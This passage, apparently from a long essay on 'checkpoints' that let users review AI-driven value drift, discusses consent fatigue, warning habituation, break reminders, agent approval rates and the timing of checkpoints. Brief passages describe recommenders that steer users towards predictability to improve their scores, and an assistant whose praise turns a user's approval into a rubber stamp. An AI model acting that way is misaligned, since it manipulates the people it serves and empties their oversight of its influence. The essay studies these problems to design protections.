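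Ammann's main example is a recommender that both predicts and influences what people want. It can improve its predictions by learning more about people or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An AI assistant might get better at choosing someone's meals by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. This can happen without anyone intending it. The person has little part in the change, and each narrower menu gives them fewer chances to reverse it.

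A commenter on Ammann's post argued that most current recommenders only choose the item a person is most likely to engage with now, and cannot plan to make anyone predictable. The commenter added that clickbait might even make people less predictable, and was more worried about systems trained to do well over many steps, which can learn to change users because doing so improves their scores. Ammann largely agreed, and attributed much of the pressure to the commercial setting in which firms use these systems. They differ over what causes the change, but users have less say over it under either explanation.

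This account gives checkpoints a purpose that partly survives the drifted-judge objection. A checkpoint in February lets Joan correct course while her values are still close to what they were in January. If it comes early enough and "change" is a real option, it can protect her ability to direct how her values change, even though nobody can prove that her final verdict is sound.

Ammann also regards blocking legitimate change as a harm, because people's freedom to shape their lives includes the freedom to change what they care about. What the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse can block such change. When people express a value as a score or a fixed statement, they begin to notice what it covers and overlook the rest. Students who watch their grade average may stop noticing whether they are still curious. Joan's note mentions friends and reading, so the screen will not show whether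 she has become more patient with her mother during the year. A monthly reminder of the note is meant to protect her from one kind of narrowing, but it could cause another by making every departure from the note feel like a lapse.

The commenter proposed instead comparing a person's values with those they would have had without the AI. This is fairer than comparing Joan with her January self, because she would have changed somewhat over the year anyway. But nobody can observe how she would have changed without the AI, and the commenter admitted that the test might prevent good changes that would never have occurred without it.

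### Whether unnoticed change is a problem in itself

Buijsman and colleagues hold that some value shifts are inauthentic because people cannot notice them. They use the term "practical identity" for the central commitments that shape how a person sees the world, deliberates and acts. A person can judge whether a new value fits this identity only if they can become aware that the value has changed. When unnoticed shifts accumulate, people end up with values they have had no chance to endorse. Such changes are also hard to undo, because the old and new values will conflict in anyone who tries.

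Part of the paper's evidence for this is about something narrower than values. It cites an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making more errors after the help stopped. They had picked up a habit of error, which is different from coming to care about something else. The awareness condition also needs careful handling, because most people never reviewed the values they grew up with. The paper requires only that a person could in principle become aware of a shift. A checkpoint can help meet that condition, though the paper acknowledges that the kind of friction it recommends needs more empirical study.

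In *Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision-Support?* (2025), the philosopher Ron Aboodi criticised the argument, saying that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them but are not a problem in themselves. He also argued that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez replied in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026) that an unperceived change can alienate people from their own identity, and that designers of AI systems must account for this. They added that language models tend to reflect WEIRD values, which makes the problem more pressing for people from other cultures.

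The disagreement is clearest when two people undergo the same unnoticed shift, one because a company planned it and the other because of an accident in the training data. On Aboodi's view, only the first has a distinct complaint, while on Buijsman and colleagues' view, both may have lost something. Some philosophers think manipulation can consist of carelessness about how one influences people. If they are right, the two views are closer, because a company that never checked for such shifts might also count as manipulative.

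Joan has a reason to want a checkpoint no matter who is right. *Manipulation, Disrespecting Autonomy, and Deliberative Projects* (Aboodi and Shlomo Cohen, 2023) describes the autonomy that manipulation disrespects as a person's deliberative project, meaning her continuing efforts to manage her conduct by committing to ideals, plans and goals. Joan's January note is a small part of such a project. A checkpoint can help her continue or revise the project even if nobody has manipulated her and she has no interest in being authentic.

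The cultural objection is harder to dismiss, at least for the wording of a checkpoint. Asking "Is that how you want it?" implies that Joan's wishes settle the matter, but another person might care more about doing their duty to their parents. Carter, one of the three authors, notes in *Weird* (2026), a post on her blog, that AI asked to describe a person tends to pick traits such as "courageous" over roles such as "mother". A checkpoint that similarly puts personal wishes ahead of duties could push people towards individualism, even though it is meant to protect their values. The sensitivity standard does not require such wording, because the reasons an answer responds to can include duties as well as wishes.

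### Two users who approve

Tomás, another invented user, did not believe in God in January. He began asking his assistant about grief after his father died, then moved on to scripture, and by December he was praying every day. At his checkpoint he says he is glad. His old note conflicts with his new faith, but that is to be expected because he wrote it as a non-believer. His gladness is also weak evidence that the change was good, since a new faith brings its own standards for judging the old life.

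Tomás's answer could still pass if he would have objected had the assistant invented passages of scripture, or had his faith made him despise his unbelieving sister. How he came to his faith also matters. If he argued with the assistant, read the texts for himself and went to services where people could disagree with him, he had many chances to turn back, and the change would be legitimate on Ammann's account. The commenter's test would probably count the change against the assistant, because Tomás might never have become religious without the assistant. This seems a reason to doubt the test. Tomás may also say that he did not choose his faith and that God called him. A checkpoint should not correct him on that, and his answer can be sensitive to reasons even if he doesn't think of his faith as a choice.

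Ben has become blunter with his colleagues, and his assistant has told him several times that he is growing in confidence. When the checkpoint asks whether he is happy with the change, he says yes because the assistant has presented it as progress. If he had become more accommodating instead, the assistant would have praised his empathy, and he would have approved of that too. This makes his approval a rubber stamp, even if his office did need him to be blunter.

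Taking someone's word for something can be reasonable. A patient who accepts a good doctor's advice is indirectly sensitive to reasons, because the doctor would have advised differently if the facts had been different. Sharma and colleagues likewise do not treat deference as a problem in itself. Ben's deference is a rubber stamp because the praise would have come whatever the facts were. If he had seen a plain description of how he now speaks to people, without the compliment, he might still have approved, perhaps because meetings are shorter and nobody has to guess what he thinks, but his approval would then have depended on facts that could have been different.

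## Why repeated prompts are clicked away

Ben approved of his new bluntness because his assistant had praised it. People also approve things because a screen is blocking what they were about to do and they are used to pressing the button. Cookie consent banners are the usual example, and Joan's monthly screen could become another. How likely that is depends on why people click banners away, which they do for more than one reason.

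### What happened to consent banners

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to track what the person does online. In 2009 the European Union changed its ePrivacy Directive to require websites to get consent before storing any cookie that was not strictly necessary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard for consent, which now has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People also have to give it through a clear action, so pre-ticked boxes and continued scrolling do not count. The aim was for people to find out who wanted their data and why, and then decide.

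The share of popular European websites showing a consent banner rose from 46% in January 2018 to about 62% once the GDPR was in force, according to figures that Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) cite in *(Un)informed Consent*. They examined 1,000 banners from these sites and found that 86% offered only a confirmation button or no choice at all. More than half used coloured buttons, hidden settings or pre-ticked boxes to steer people towards agreeing.

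The team then ran three experiments on a German shopping website, with 82,890 visitors between November 2018 and March 2019. The site showed different versions of the banner, and the researchers logged what people clicked. Position mattered a great deal, probably because a box in the bottom left corner covered the text people had come to read. But visitors behaved in much the same way whether the banner mentioned "cookies" or "your data", and whether or not it linked to a privacy policy.

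Pre-ticked boxes had the largest effect. One version of the banner listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, each with its own box. Among visitors who submitted an answer, 84% accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% when they were empty. Cookiebot, which supplies banners, gave the researchers about three million records from 2,000 other websites. In those records, the figures were 99% and 6%.

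These answers fail the sensitivity standard. The two groups of visitors should have held similar views about tracking, yet nearly all of the difference between their answers came from whether the boxes were already ticked. The refusals are no better evidence of thought than the acceptances, since a person who submits an empty form has also kept the default. The median response time for the simpler banners was four to five seconds.

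In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that added a consent pop-up to every fourth page they visited, until each had dealt with 32 pop-ups. They accepted everything 55% of the time and rejected everything 34% of the time. They chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of the 1,280 responses, and in 93% of cases they never went past the first page of the pop-up.

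The table shows how much each change of layout altered the result.

| Change to the banner | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from a bar at the top to a box at the bottom left | Visitors who responded rose from 2.9% to 37.1% | Utz and colleagues |
| Category boxes ticked in advance | Acceptance of all categories rose from 0.16% to 84% of submitted answers | Utz and colleagues |
| "Reject all" removed from the first page | Acceptance rose by 22 to 23 percentage points | Nouwens and colleagues |
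| Purposes or companies listed on the first page | Acceptance fell by 8 to 20 percentage points | Nouwens and colleagues |
| Pop-up blocks the page until answered | No change in acceptance, but people ignored it far less often | Nouwens and colleagues |

After the experiment, Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their own answers. Twenty-five of the 40 did not fully agree that it matched what they wanted, and 11 of those disagreed at least somewhat. They most often blamed the design of the pop-ups, including their frequency. Most participants were young and well educated, and few had lived with European banners, so they had probably built up less of a habit than a typical European user.

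A banner that steers people can also leave them unsure what they agreed to. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) tested consent dialogs on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more uses of their data than the control group, were worse at recalling their choice, and regretted it more often.

Well-made consent requests were rare in Europe, so it is too early to conclude that they cannot work. When Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 of the most visited websites in the United Kingdom, only 11.8% met three basic legal conditions: consent required an explicit action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were pre-ticked. Half of the sites had no "reject all" button anywhere.

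But fair layouts don't make people refuse in large numbers either. In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to randomise the design of cookie banners. People accepted all cookies more than half of the time, even when the design did not push them to. Some of them may not mind being tracked, but the acceptance rate can't distinguish them from people who just wanted to read the page.

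In the German experiment, refusing everything on a pre-ticked list took five or six extra clicks, yet visitors still refused at close to the rate for a banner with a plain "Decline" button. Those who refused presumably already had an opinion about tracking, and the banner let them act on it. Joan has no such opinion about her year, and a checkpoint is supposed to help her form one.

### The EU's attempt to reduce the number of banners

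In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again for consent to cookies. Some cookies would no longer need consent, including those that measure advertising chosen to fit the page or limit how often a person sees an ad.

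The Council left out a bigger change, Article 88b of the proposal, which would have let people express their choice through a signal, for example from their browser, instead of answering each site separately. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, wrote that this change could have freed the European internet of cookie banners, and that the Council moved to delete it after intensive lobbying. The Council removed it on 18 June, and 19 organisations have since asked for it back, as Rijo (2026) reported in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*.

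None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the groups in Parliament disagreed widely in early October.

The Council's version would mean fewer banners and longer gaps between them. That should reduce fatigue, but people could still answer the remaining banners in four seconds.

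### Four causes that need different remedies

People who complain about "consent fatigue" are usually describing several problems at once. One is habituation, which means paying less attention to a signal as it is repeated. It can affect even a fair and well-written prompt, and the obvious remedies are to show the prompt less often or to change it.

A choice can also have no consequences that the person notices. The website usually looks the same whether someone accepts or declines, and they can't see what happens to their data. When Utz and colleagues asked visitors to a site what they thought declining would do, 28 of the 94 who answered expected to lose access, 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted, and only four said explicitly that they could keep using it. The respondents were survey volunteers and a very small share of the site's visitors. Still, people who think that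 refusing will either lock them out or achieve nothing have little reason to consider it, even the first time they see a banner.

Layout is a separate problem from habituation because it can influence people who are seeing a prompt for the first time. Hiding the option to refuse behind another click works on someone who is paying moderate attention but is in a hurry. Unlike habituation, this kind of design is something a regulator can ban.

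The number of parties seeking consent adds to the burden, because each website asks for itself and often for many other companies. The consent tools that Nouwens and colleagues examined listed a median of 315 outside companies, and reading a typical site's descriptions of them would have taken about 32 minutes. Nobody could have decided carefully on every site, so clicking without reading was a sensible response to the total number of requests, even if any single banner deserved a careful answer.

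The survey on the German site found a mix of these causes. Of 61 people who had clicked the banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, 16 because they thought the site would not work otherwise, 13 out of habit and 11 to protect their privacy. People could give more than one reason. The annoyance could have come from repetition, the layout or the number of sites with banners.

### How attention to warnings fades

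The best evidence on habituation comes from security warnings, such as the messages a browser shows before it opens a dangerous page. Most earlier studies looked at a single session, but in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer, first in a brain scanner and then on their own phones.

In the first experiment, 15 people lay in the scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 160 images of warnings mixed with 100 images of ordinary software, for three seconds each, and rated how serious each warning was. An eye tracker counted how often their gaze settled on a point in the image. The average fell from 9.1 times per warning on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Activity in brain regions that process what people see also declined as the warnings repeated within a day.

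Some of the lost attention returned overnight. According to the researchers, the brain compares each warning with a memory of earlier ones and responds less when they match, so the response recovers as the memory fades. But the recovery did not make up for the overall decline, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery.

Half of the warnings changed their appearance from one showing to the next by gaining a symbol or a red background, shaking, or growing larger. Attention to these warnings fell more slowly, both within a day and across the week, but did not recover more strongly overnight. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, an earlier paper on the same technique, also found less habituation to changing warnings. It scanned 25 people and then tracked the mouse movements of 80 others on their own computers.

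Vance and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people heeded warnings, not just whether they looked at them, and used a more realistic number than 160 a day. Participants installed apps on their phones for three weeks and saw fewer than five warnings a day about what the apps would be allowed to do. Even so, they heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed. The decline was slower when the warnings changed appearance, and people who saw these warnings were still heeding them at a high rate at the end. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) summarised the benefit as people heeding warnings 20 percent more of the time.

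So a change of appearance can keep people looking for at least three weeks, but it could do less for a checkpoint. The right response to a security warning is usually to avoid the risky app or page, and a person who notices the warning has done most of what is needed. If Joan's checkpoint shook and turned red, she might read the question more carefully, but she would still have to work out what she thinks about her year.

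People also carry habits from one prompt to another. Vance and colleagues cite a study in which people remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and responded the same way to new ones, even when the risk was different. In another study, only 14% of people immediately noticed when the text changed after a rapid series of identical messages.

The same carry-over occurs with consent dialogs. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept* (2010) reports an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests, and button text that made clear the decision was voluntary, lowered the rate of consent. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, presumably because years of installing software had taught them that they had to press "accept" to continue. The researchers distinguished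 careful answers from automatic ones by how long people took and whether they opened the help page.

This result can be read as hopeful, because a few words suggesting a real choice made a measurable difference even though participants had the same habits whichever version they saw. It also means that people can respond automatically to a prompt they have never seen before, if it looks like something they have learned to dismiss.

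### Break reminders and time limits on social apps

Break reminders resemble checkpoints more closely than banners do, because they concern how people spend their time. The most useful figures come from documents that became public when US states sued TikTok and Meta, the owner of Instagram. The states chose what to highlight, and the companies had not planned to publish the documents.

TikTok set a default prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that in the company's own test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. An average user who stopped at the prompt would have saved about 48 minutes, so the drop could have come from about three in every hundred such users stopping while everyone else carried on.

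The test does not rule out an effective time prompt, because TikTok may not have wanted this one to work very well. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that Kentucky's complaint alleges the company planned to "revisit the design" if the feature reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. TikTok's leading measure of the feature's success was public trust gained through media coverage.

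Instagram's Take a Break, launched in 2021 to suggest a pause after someone has scrolled for a set time, had a different problem: hardly anyone switched it on. Meta's *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) said that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them. An internal document presented at a trial in Oakland in August 2026 showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature at one point, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety* (2026). Both figures can be true because the first covers only teenagers who had set the reminders, and 90% of 1.8% is about 1.6% of teenagers. Neither figure shows how many teenagers stopped scrolling when a reminder appeared.

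By a stricter measure, the figure was lower still. George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Meta, testified that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched the reminder on and then taken the break (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). He also said that Meta had considered switching the reminder on for everyone but refused because it expected this to hurt its core metrics. The figure for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, was higher but still low, at 8.7% according to SBS.

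Most of the teenagers never saw a break reminder because the setting was off by default, so these percentages mainly show the effect of that default and don't prove that teenagers ignore reminders. Meta turned the reminder on for all teen accounts in late 2024. The share of teenagers who now stop when it appears would be a much better test, but the testimony did not include it. The closest evidence is Mosseri's comment that the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

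Meta has since agreed in a settlement to limit teenagers in participating states to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook. They could turn the limit off only with a parent's permission. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Psychiatric Times (2026) described it in August. Such a limit may well reduce use more than a reminder does, but it would do so by taking the decision away from the teenager, so use could fall without anyone having reconsidered it.

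### Approval rates for AI agents

People who use AI agents also face repeated requests for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted by Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

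A high approval rate does not by itself show that users approve commands without reviewing them. Most of the commands are probably routine and safe, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. For a more telling comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work.

Users may reject plans more often than commands because plans are longer, leave more room for disagreement, and come up less often. Rejecting a plan also has an immediate benefit, since the user can ask for a better one, whereas rejecting a routine command mostly delays the work. The figures don't show which of these reasons matters most. They do show that a program can ask for approval without getting a yes almost every time, even from users who approve nearly everything else it proposes.

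### How far a checkpoint shares these causes

Joan would see 12 checkpoints a year, or about one in every 122 sessions. The people in the phone experiment saw around 100 warnings in three weeks, and Joan would need more than eight years to see that many. Her memory of each checkpoint would also have a month to fade before the next one, whereas the people in the scanner had a night. Nobody has tested recovery over a gap that long, but people should habituate much less to the checkpoint itself than to banners.

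The greater danger is that Joan already dismisses notices out of habit. Vance and colleagues cite research on some 40,000 Android users, who received an average of about 26 notifications a day. If Joan lives in Washington and her assistant opens each session with the disclosure that state law requires, she will see more than 120 of those disclosures between checkpoints. She would probably dismiss a checkpoint with the same box and button just as automatically. Making checkpoints rare does not solve this, so they also have to look different from the notices around them. Her January note may help, since no other pop-up she sees contains her own words.

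Joan cares about her friends more than most people care about advertising cookies, and she understands what losing them would mean, so a question about her own life gives her a better reason to stop and think. But she will barely feel the effects of another month of carrying on, and the conversation she opened the assistant for is one tap away. She still has a reason to hurry, as people do with privacy prompts, where clicking through brings a small benefit now and a vague harm later.

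What happens after Joan answers may matter more. If she chooses to shorten her sessions and notices no difference the next day, she will conclude that the button does nothing, as some visitors to the German site believed about declining cookies. The rejected plans in Claude Code suggest that people will push back when it changes what they get next. That is encouraging for a checkpoint whose options have prompt and visible effects, though programmers correcting a plan for their own project may know much more clearly what they want than Joan does.

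Of these causes, only layout applies fully to a checkpoint. The effect of a missing "reject" button doesn't depend on repetition, so it would be just as strong on a question that Joan sees once a year. Whoever designs the screen can choose which button is larger, which one is already selected and how many taps each answer takes. A layout that pushed her towards "change" would be no better, because a high rate of changes would not show reconsideration, just as it did not at Checkpoint A.

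Joan has one assistant and would have one checkpoint, so for now she has no reason to click it away because too many companies are asking. That could change if checkpoints became common. Suppose she also had a video feed, a shopping adviser and a companion app, and the company behind each of the four products asked her once a month whether the product was changing her. She would then get 48 checkpoints a year, nearly one a week, though each company could truthfully say it rarely asked.

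The browser setting that the Council removed from the cookie reform would be of limited use to her here. It can refuse tracking on every website because her view of tracking is likely to stay the same from site to site and month to month, but it could not record in advance whether she will be content with the next six months.

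## Deciding when a checkpoint appears

Joan's checkpoint has so far appeared on the first Sunday of each month. A date is the simplest trigger. A designer could instead use the length of a single session, the total time a person has spent with the assistant, or a sign that something about the person has changed, though some of these would never produce a checkpoint for Joan.

### Four triggers

Joan has four 40-minute sessions a day, which add up to about 973 hours a year. A trigger set at three unbroken hours would never fire for her, and neither would one set at 45 minutes. A trigger set at 30 minutes would fire in every session, or 1,460 times a year. Because her sessions are all the same length, no trigger based on session time can give her an occasional checkpoint.

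A trigger based on accumulated use adds up Joan's time however she divides it. If it were set at 80 hours, she would get a checkpoint every 30 days, or every 15 if she doubled her use. This makes sense if more use means more influence, which isn't always true. Someone who talks to an assistant about their marriage for ten minutes a day would wait 16 months for a first checkpoint, while someone who uses it for spreadsheets all day would get one every couple of weeks.

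If checkpoints appear on fixed calendar dates, both of these people see them equally often and know when to expect them. Scheduling them requires no information about either person. But the dates are unrelated to what is happening in their lives. The question may seem pointless after a quiet month, and if Joan started to rely on the assistant after a bereavement in early June, the July checkpoint would come weeks late.

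A checkpoint triggered by a detected change could appear when there is something to review. For example, it might appear if the share of Joan's conversations about personal problems doubled. How well this works depends on what the operator can measure.

| Trigger | When Joan would see it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date: first Sunday of the month | 12 times a year | Slow change, whatever the pattern of use | Sudden change between dates |
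| Continuous session: three hours | Never | A single very long sitting | Heavy use in short sessions |
| Accumulated use: every 80 hours | About every 30 days | Heavy use, however the person divides it | People whom a little use affects strongly |
| Detected change: more conversations about personal problems | When the share doubles | A shift that shows up in the data | A shift that leaves no trace there |

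### Why session length is a weak signal

Joan is invented, but her pattern of use is realistic. *Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues, 2024) recorded the phone use of 71 young adults who scored high on a smartphone addiction questionnaire. In an ordinary week, they averaged 214 minutes and about 95 visits a day on the apps they had chosen to have monitored. The average visit lasted a little over two minutes, so a session-time trigger would have missed most of this use.

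Session length was also a poor indicator of who felt dependent on AI. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 US chatbot users aged 18 to 25, 74 of whom said they felt dependent. The researchers asked when people had started using chatbots, how often they used them, how long they spent in one sitting and whether their use had grown. Only frequency and growth clearly separated the dependent users from the others. The typical dependent user turned to a chatbot several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, while the typical non-dependent user did so several times a week and said it had increased a little.

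This result is partly unsurprising, because participants included constant use in what they meant by dependence. The researchers also counted only large differences between the groups, so session length could still have a weaker link with dependence. And someone can feel dependent without having drifted, for example by relying heavily on a chatbot for coursework without caring about anything new. Milton and colleagues say their findings are not enough to justify immediate policy reform, though they suggest that lawmakers consider frequency as well as the three-hour rule.

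### How often to ask

More checkpoints would give Joan more chances to notice a change, but people pay less attention to a prompt as it is repeated. To illustrate how these two effects could combine, suppose that *N* checkpoints a year produce *N*/(1 + *N*/12) attentive reviews, in which the user really considers the question. This formula is invented, and no study supports it or the number 12 in it.

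| Schedule | Checkpoints a year | Attentive reviews | Share that get attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Monthly | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Weekly | 52 | 9.75 | 19% |
| Daily | 365 | 11.6 | 3% |

Moving from monthly to weekly checkpoints adds 40 checkpoints a year but fewer than four attentive reviews, and moving from weekly to daily adds another 313 checkpoints but fewer than two attentive reviews. The total number of attentive reviews stays below 12 a year at any frequency.

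Each checkpoint also takes some of the user's time and patience. Let *c* be this burden as a fraction of the value of one attentive review. At *N* checkpoints a year, one more adds about 1/(1 + *N*/12)² attentive reviews, and it is worth adding as long as this is more than *c*. The best number is therefore 12(1/√*c* − 1) a year, which is 12 when *c* is 1/4 and 36 when *c* is 1/16.

These answers depend heavily on the invented 12. If the true number were 4, monthly checkpoints would yield 3 attentive reviews and weekly ones only 3.7, so there would be little reason to schedule them more often than monthly. If it were 52, weekly checkpoints would yield 26 attentive reviews and monthly ones 9.75. The formula may also overestimate the benefit of frequent checkpoints. If daily checkpoints taught people to dismiss the screen on sight, they could produce fewer attentive reviews than monthly ones.

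To replace the formula, an operator would have to assign users at random to different schedules for a year or more and measure how often their answers depended on what had happened to them. *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2018) cites a health programme whose first reminder email succeeded 28% of the time and whose fifth succeeded 18% of the time. Data on checkpoints might show a similar decline, but the formula gives every checkpoint in a year the same chance of getting attention. A realistic curve would need to include both the gap between checkpoints and the number a person has already seen.

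The right gap also depends on how fast people drift. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how far apart to place checks on an AI agent during a long task. If each step has at least a probability *p* of being correct given that the earlier steps were, then a run of *L* steps is entirely correct with a probability of at least *p* to the power *L*. The designer picks the longest run that keeps this lower bound above a chosen target, which is 13 steps when *p* is 95% and the target is 50%.

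Replacing steps with weeks gives a rough analogy for Joan. If she had a 5% chance each week of changing in a way she would reject, and wanted at least an even chance of having nothing to correct at each review, she would need a checkpoint at least every 13 weeks. But nobody has measured that 5%. The analogy is also limited because an agent's step is right or wrong when it happens, whereas a year could add up to a change Joan would reject even if each week was fine on its own.

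### When it is rational not to reconsider

Even if Joan gave every checkpoint her full attention, constant review could be a mistake. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people make plans partly because they don't have time to keep rethinking everything. A plan saves them that effort only if they usually leave it alone. Bratman therefore judges a failure to reconsider by whether the habits behind it serve the person well in the long run. Someone with good habits can reasonably keep to a plan even when a review would have led them to a better one.

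Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) describes a resolution as an intention people form to resist desires they expect to have later. Temptation tends to change their judgment as well as their desires, so by ten in the evening another drink seems like a good idea. If they reconsider then, they are likely to give in and think they are being sensible. Holton argues that it can therefore be rational to keep a resolution without reconsidering it, and he sees weakness of will as revising resolutions too readily.

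Suppose that at her March checkpoint, Joan resolves to ring a friend before she takes a problem to the assistant. If she were asked on screen every evening whether she still wanted to do this, she would have about 30 chances a month to drop the resolution, each when she was tired and already had the assistant open. The question would be presented as support for her autonomy, but it could lead her to give up the resolution sooner than if she were never asked.

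Bratman and Holton defend plans and resolutions that people have made, so their view can't be answered by saying that Joan drifted because she did not reconsider. She never decided to see her friends less, so leaving that change unexamined does not protect any decision of hers. Holton also accepts that people should reconsider when circumstances have changed in important ways, and without a review Joan may not find out that they have.

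Their arguments suit a fixed and fairly distant date. If Joan decides in January to review her use on the first Sunday of each month, she has a good reason to leave the question alone on other days, because she knows when she will return to it. She could also choose the time of day in advance, perhaps after breakfast, so that she doesn't face the question just when she most wants to talk to the assistant.

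### What compulsory gambling breaks do

The largest experiments on pauses come from online gambling, where an operator can impose a break and record what the player does next. Norsk Tipping, the Norwegian government's gambling operator, imposes a break on anyone who has played on its website for an hour without stopping. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) randomly varied the length of this break among 21,129 players for five weeks in 2020 (*The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*).

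After a 90-second break, the median wait before players gambled again was about 30 seconds. It was 1.6 minutes after a five-minute break and about 6.5 minutes after a 15-minute break. After a quarter of the 15-minute breaks, players stayed away for at least another 40 minutes. Longer breaks therefore delayed the next bet by more than their own length, though most players still came back quickly.

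The longer breaks did not change how much people bet on their return. The typical player staked about a fifth less in the hour after a break than in the hour before, whatever the break's length, probably because unusually intense sessions tend to be followed by calmer ones. Telling players how much they had bet, won and lost that day made no consistent difference either. Hopfgartner and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which students who had played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes reported stronger cravings after an eight-minute break than after a three-minute one or none. The Norwegian players showed no sign of stronger cravings in their betting, although nobody asked them about cravings.

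Most of the benefit disappeared when the experiment ended. In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) followed the players after everyone went back to 90-second breaks. Only those who had been through more than nine 15-minute breaks still waited noticeably longer (60% to 66%) before playing again. In every group, about 97% of players placed at least one more bet with the operator after the experiment. This is some evidence that longer breaks do not drive customers away, though the researchers could not see whether people also gambled elsewhere.

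These breaks have the same loophole as the three-hour reminders, because a person can avoid them by playing for 50 minutes, stopping briefly and starting again. Several casinos have introduced compulsory 15-minute breaks after three hours of play, according to AIFS's *What characteristics of pokies gambling sessions are associated with higher risk gambling?*, a report on Australian poker-machine players.

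Another operator made British online casino players stop for an hour once they had deposited money ten times within 24 hours (Auer and Griffiths, 2022, *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*). The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that the share of players who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45% on the day of a break, and the share who stopped depositing rose from 27% to 68%.

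This is a much bigger effect than the Norwegian breaks had, and the trigger would catch someone who plays in short bursts. But the break was four times as long as the longest one in Norway, and the operator imposed it on everyone who reached ten deposits, so there was no randomized control group. Some of those players may have stopped because they had run out of money.

No one asked players what they wanted during these breaks, so the results measure the effect of stopping, not of reconsidering. A 15-minute pause may be long enough for the excitement of a game to fade, but it won't make Joan feel as she did in January. At a checkpoint, a pause would mainly give her time to think before she answers, and the Norwegian results suggest that waiting 90 seconds does little by itself.

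### Varying and timing the prompts

If people stop noticing a prompt, a designer can change it. Kovacs and colleagues tested this with HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook. Its interventions include a visible timer, a hidden news feed and a ten-second wait before the site opens. In the first experiment, 217 new users alternated between periods when every visit had the same intervention and periods when each visit had a randomly chosen one. Rotating the interventions cut the estimated time on a site from 146 to 96 seconds a day.

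Rotating the devices also led more people to stop using the extension. After a week, 68% of those who had started with a fixed device still had it installed, compared with 39% of those who had started with rotation. The researchers acknowledge that the users who left may have been those the devices did not help, which would make rotation look more effective than it was. A later experiment with 93 new users tested a short message that explained the rotation whenever a new device appeared. After a week, 79% of users who received the message were still using the extension, compared with 44% of those who did not.

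A checkpoint that keeps changing needs an explanation, or users may switch it off. Joan might accept a different question each month if she knew to expect one. Unpredictable dates would make the checkpoint harder to ignore, but she could no longer leave the matter alone until a known date.

Time2Stop adapted the timing instead. It used phone data to predict when a person was overusing an app they had asked it to monitor. The person then had to leave the app or type 12 random digits to continue. Over four weeks, each participant had days with randomly timed prompts, days with prompts timed by a model trained once on their earlier behaviour, and days with a model that also learned every night from their feedback. On some of the days with the learning model, the prompt gave reasons for appearing, such as the person's location or recent app use.

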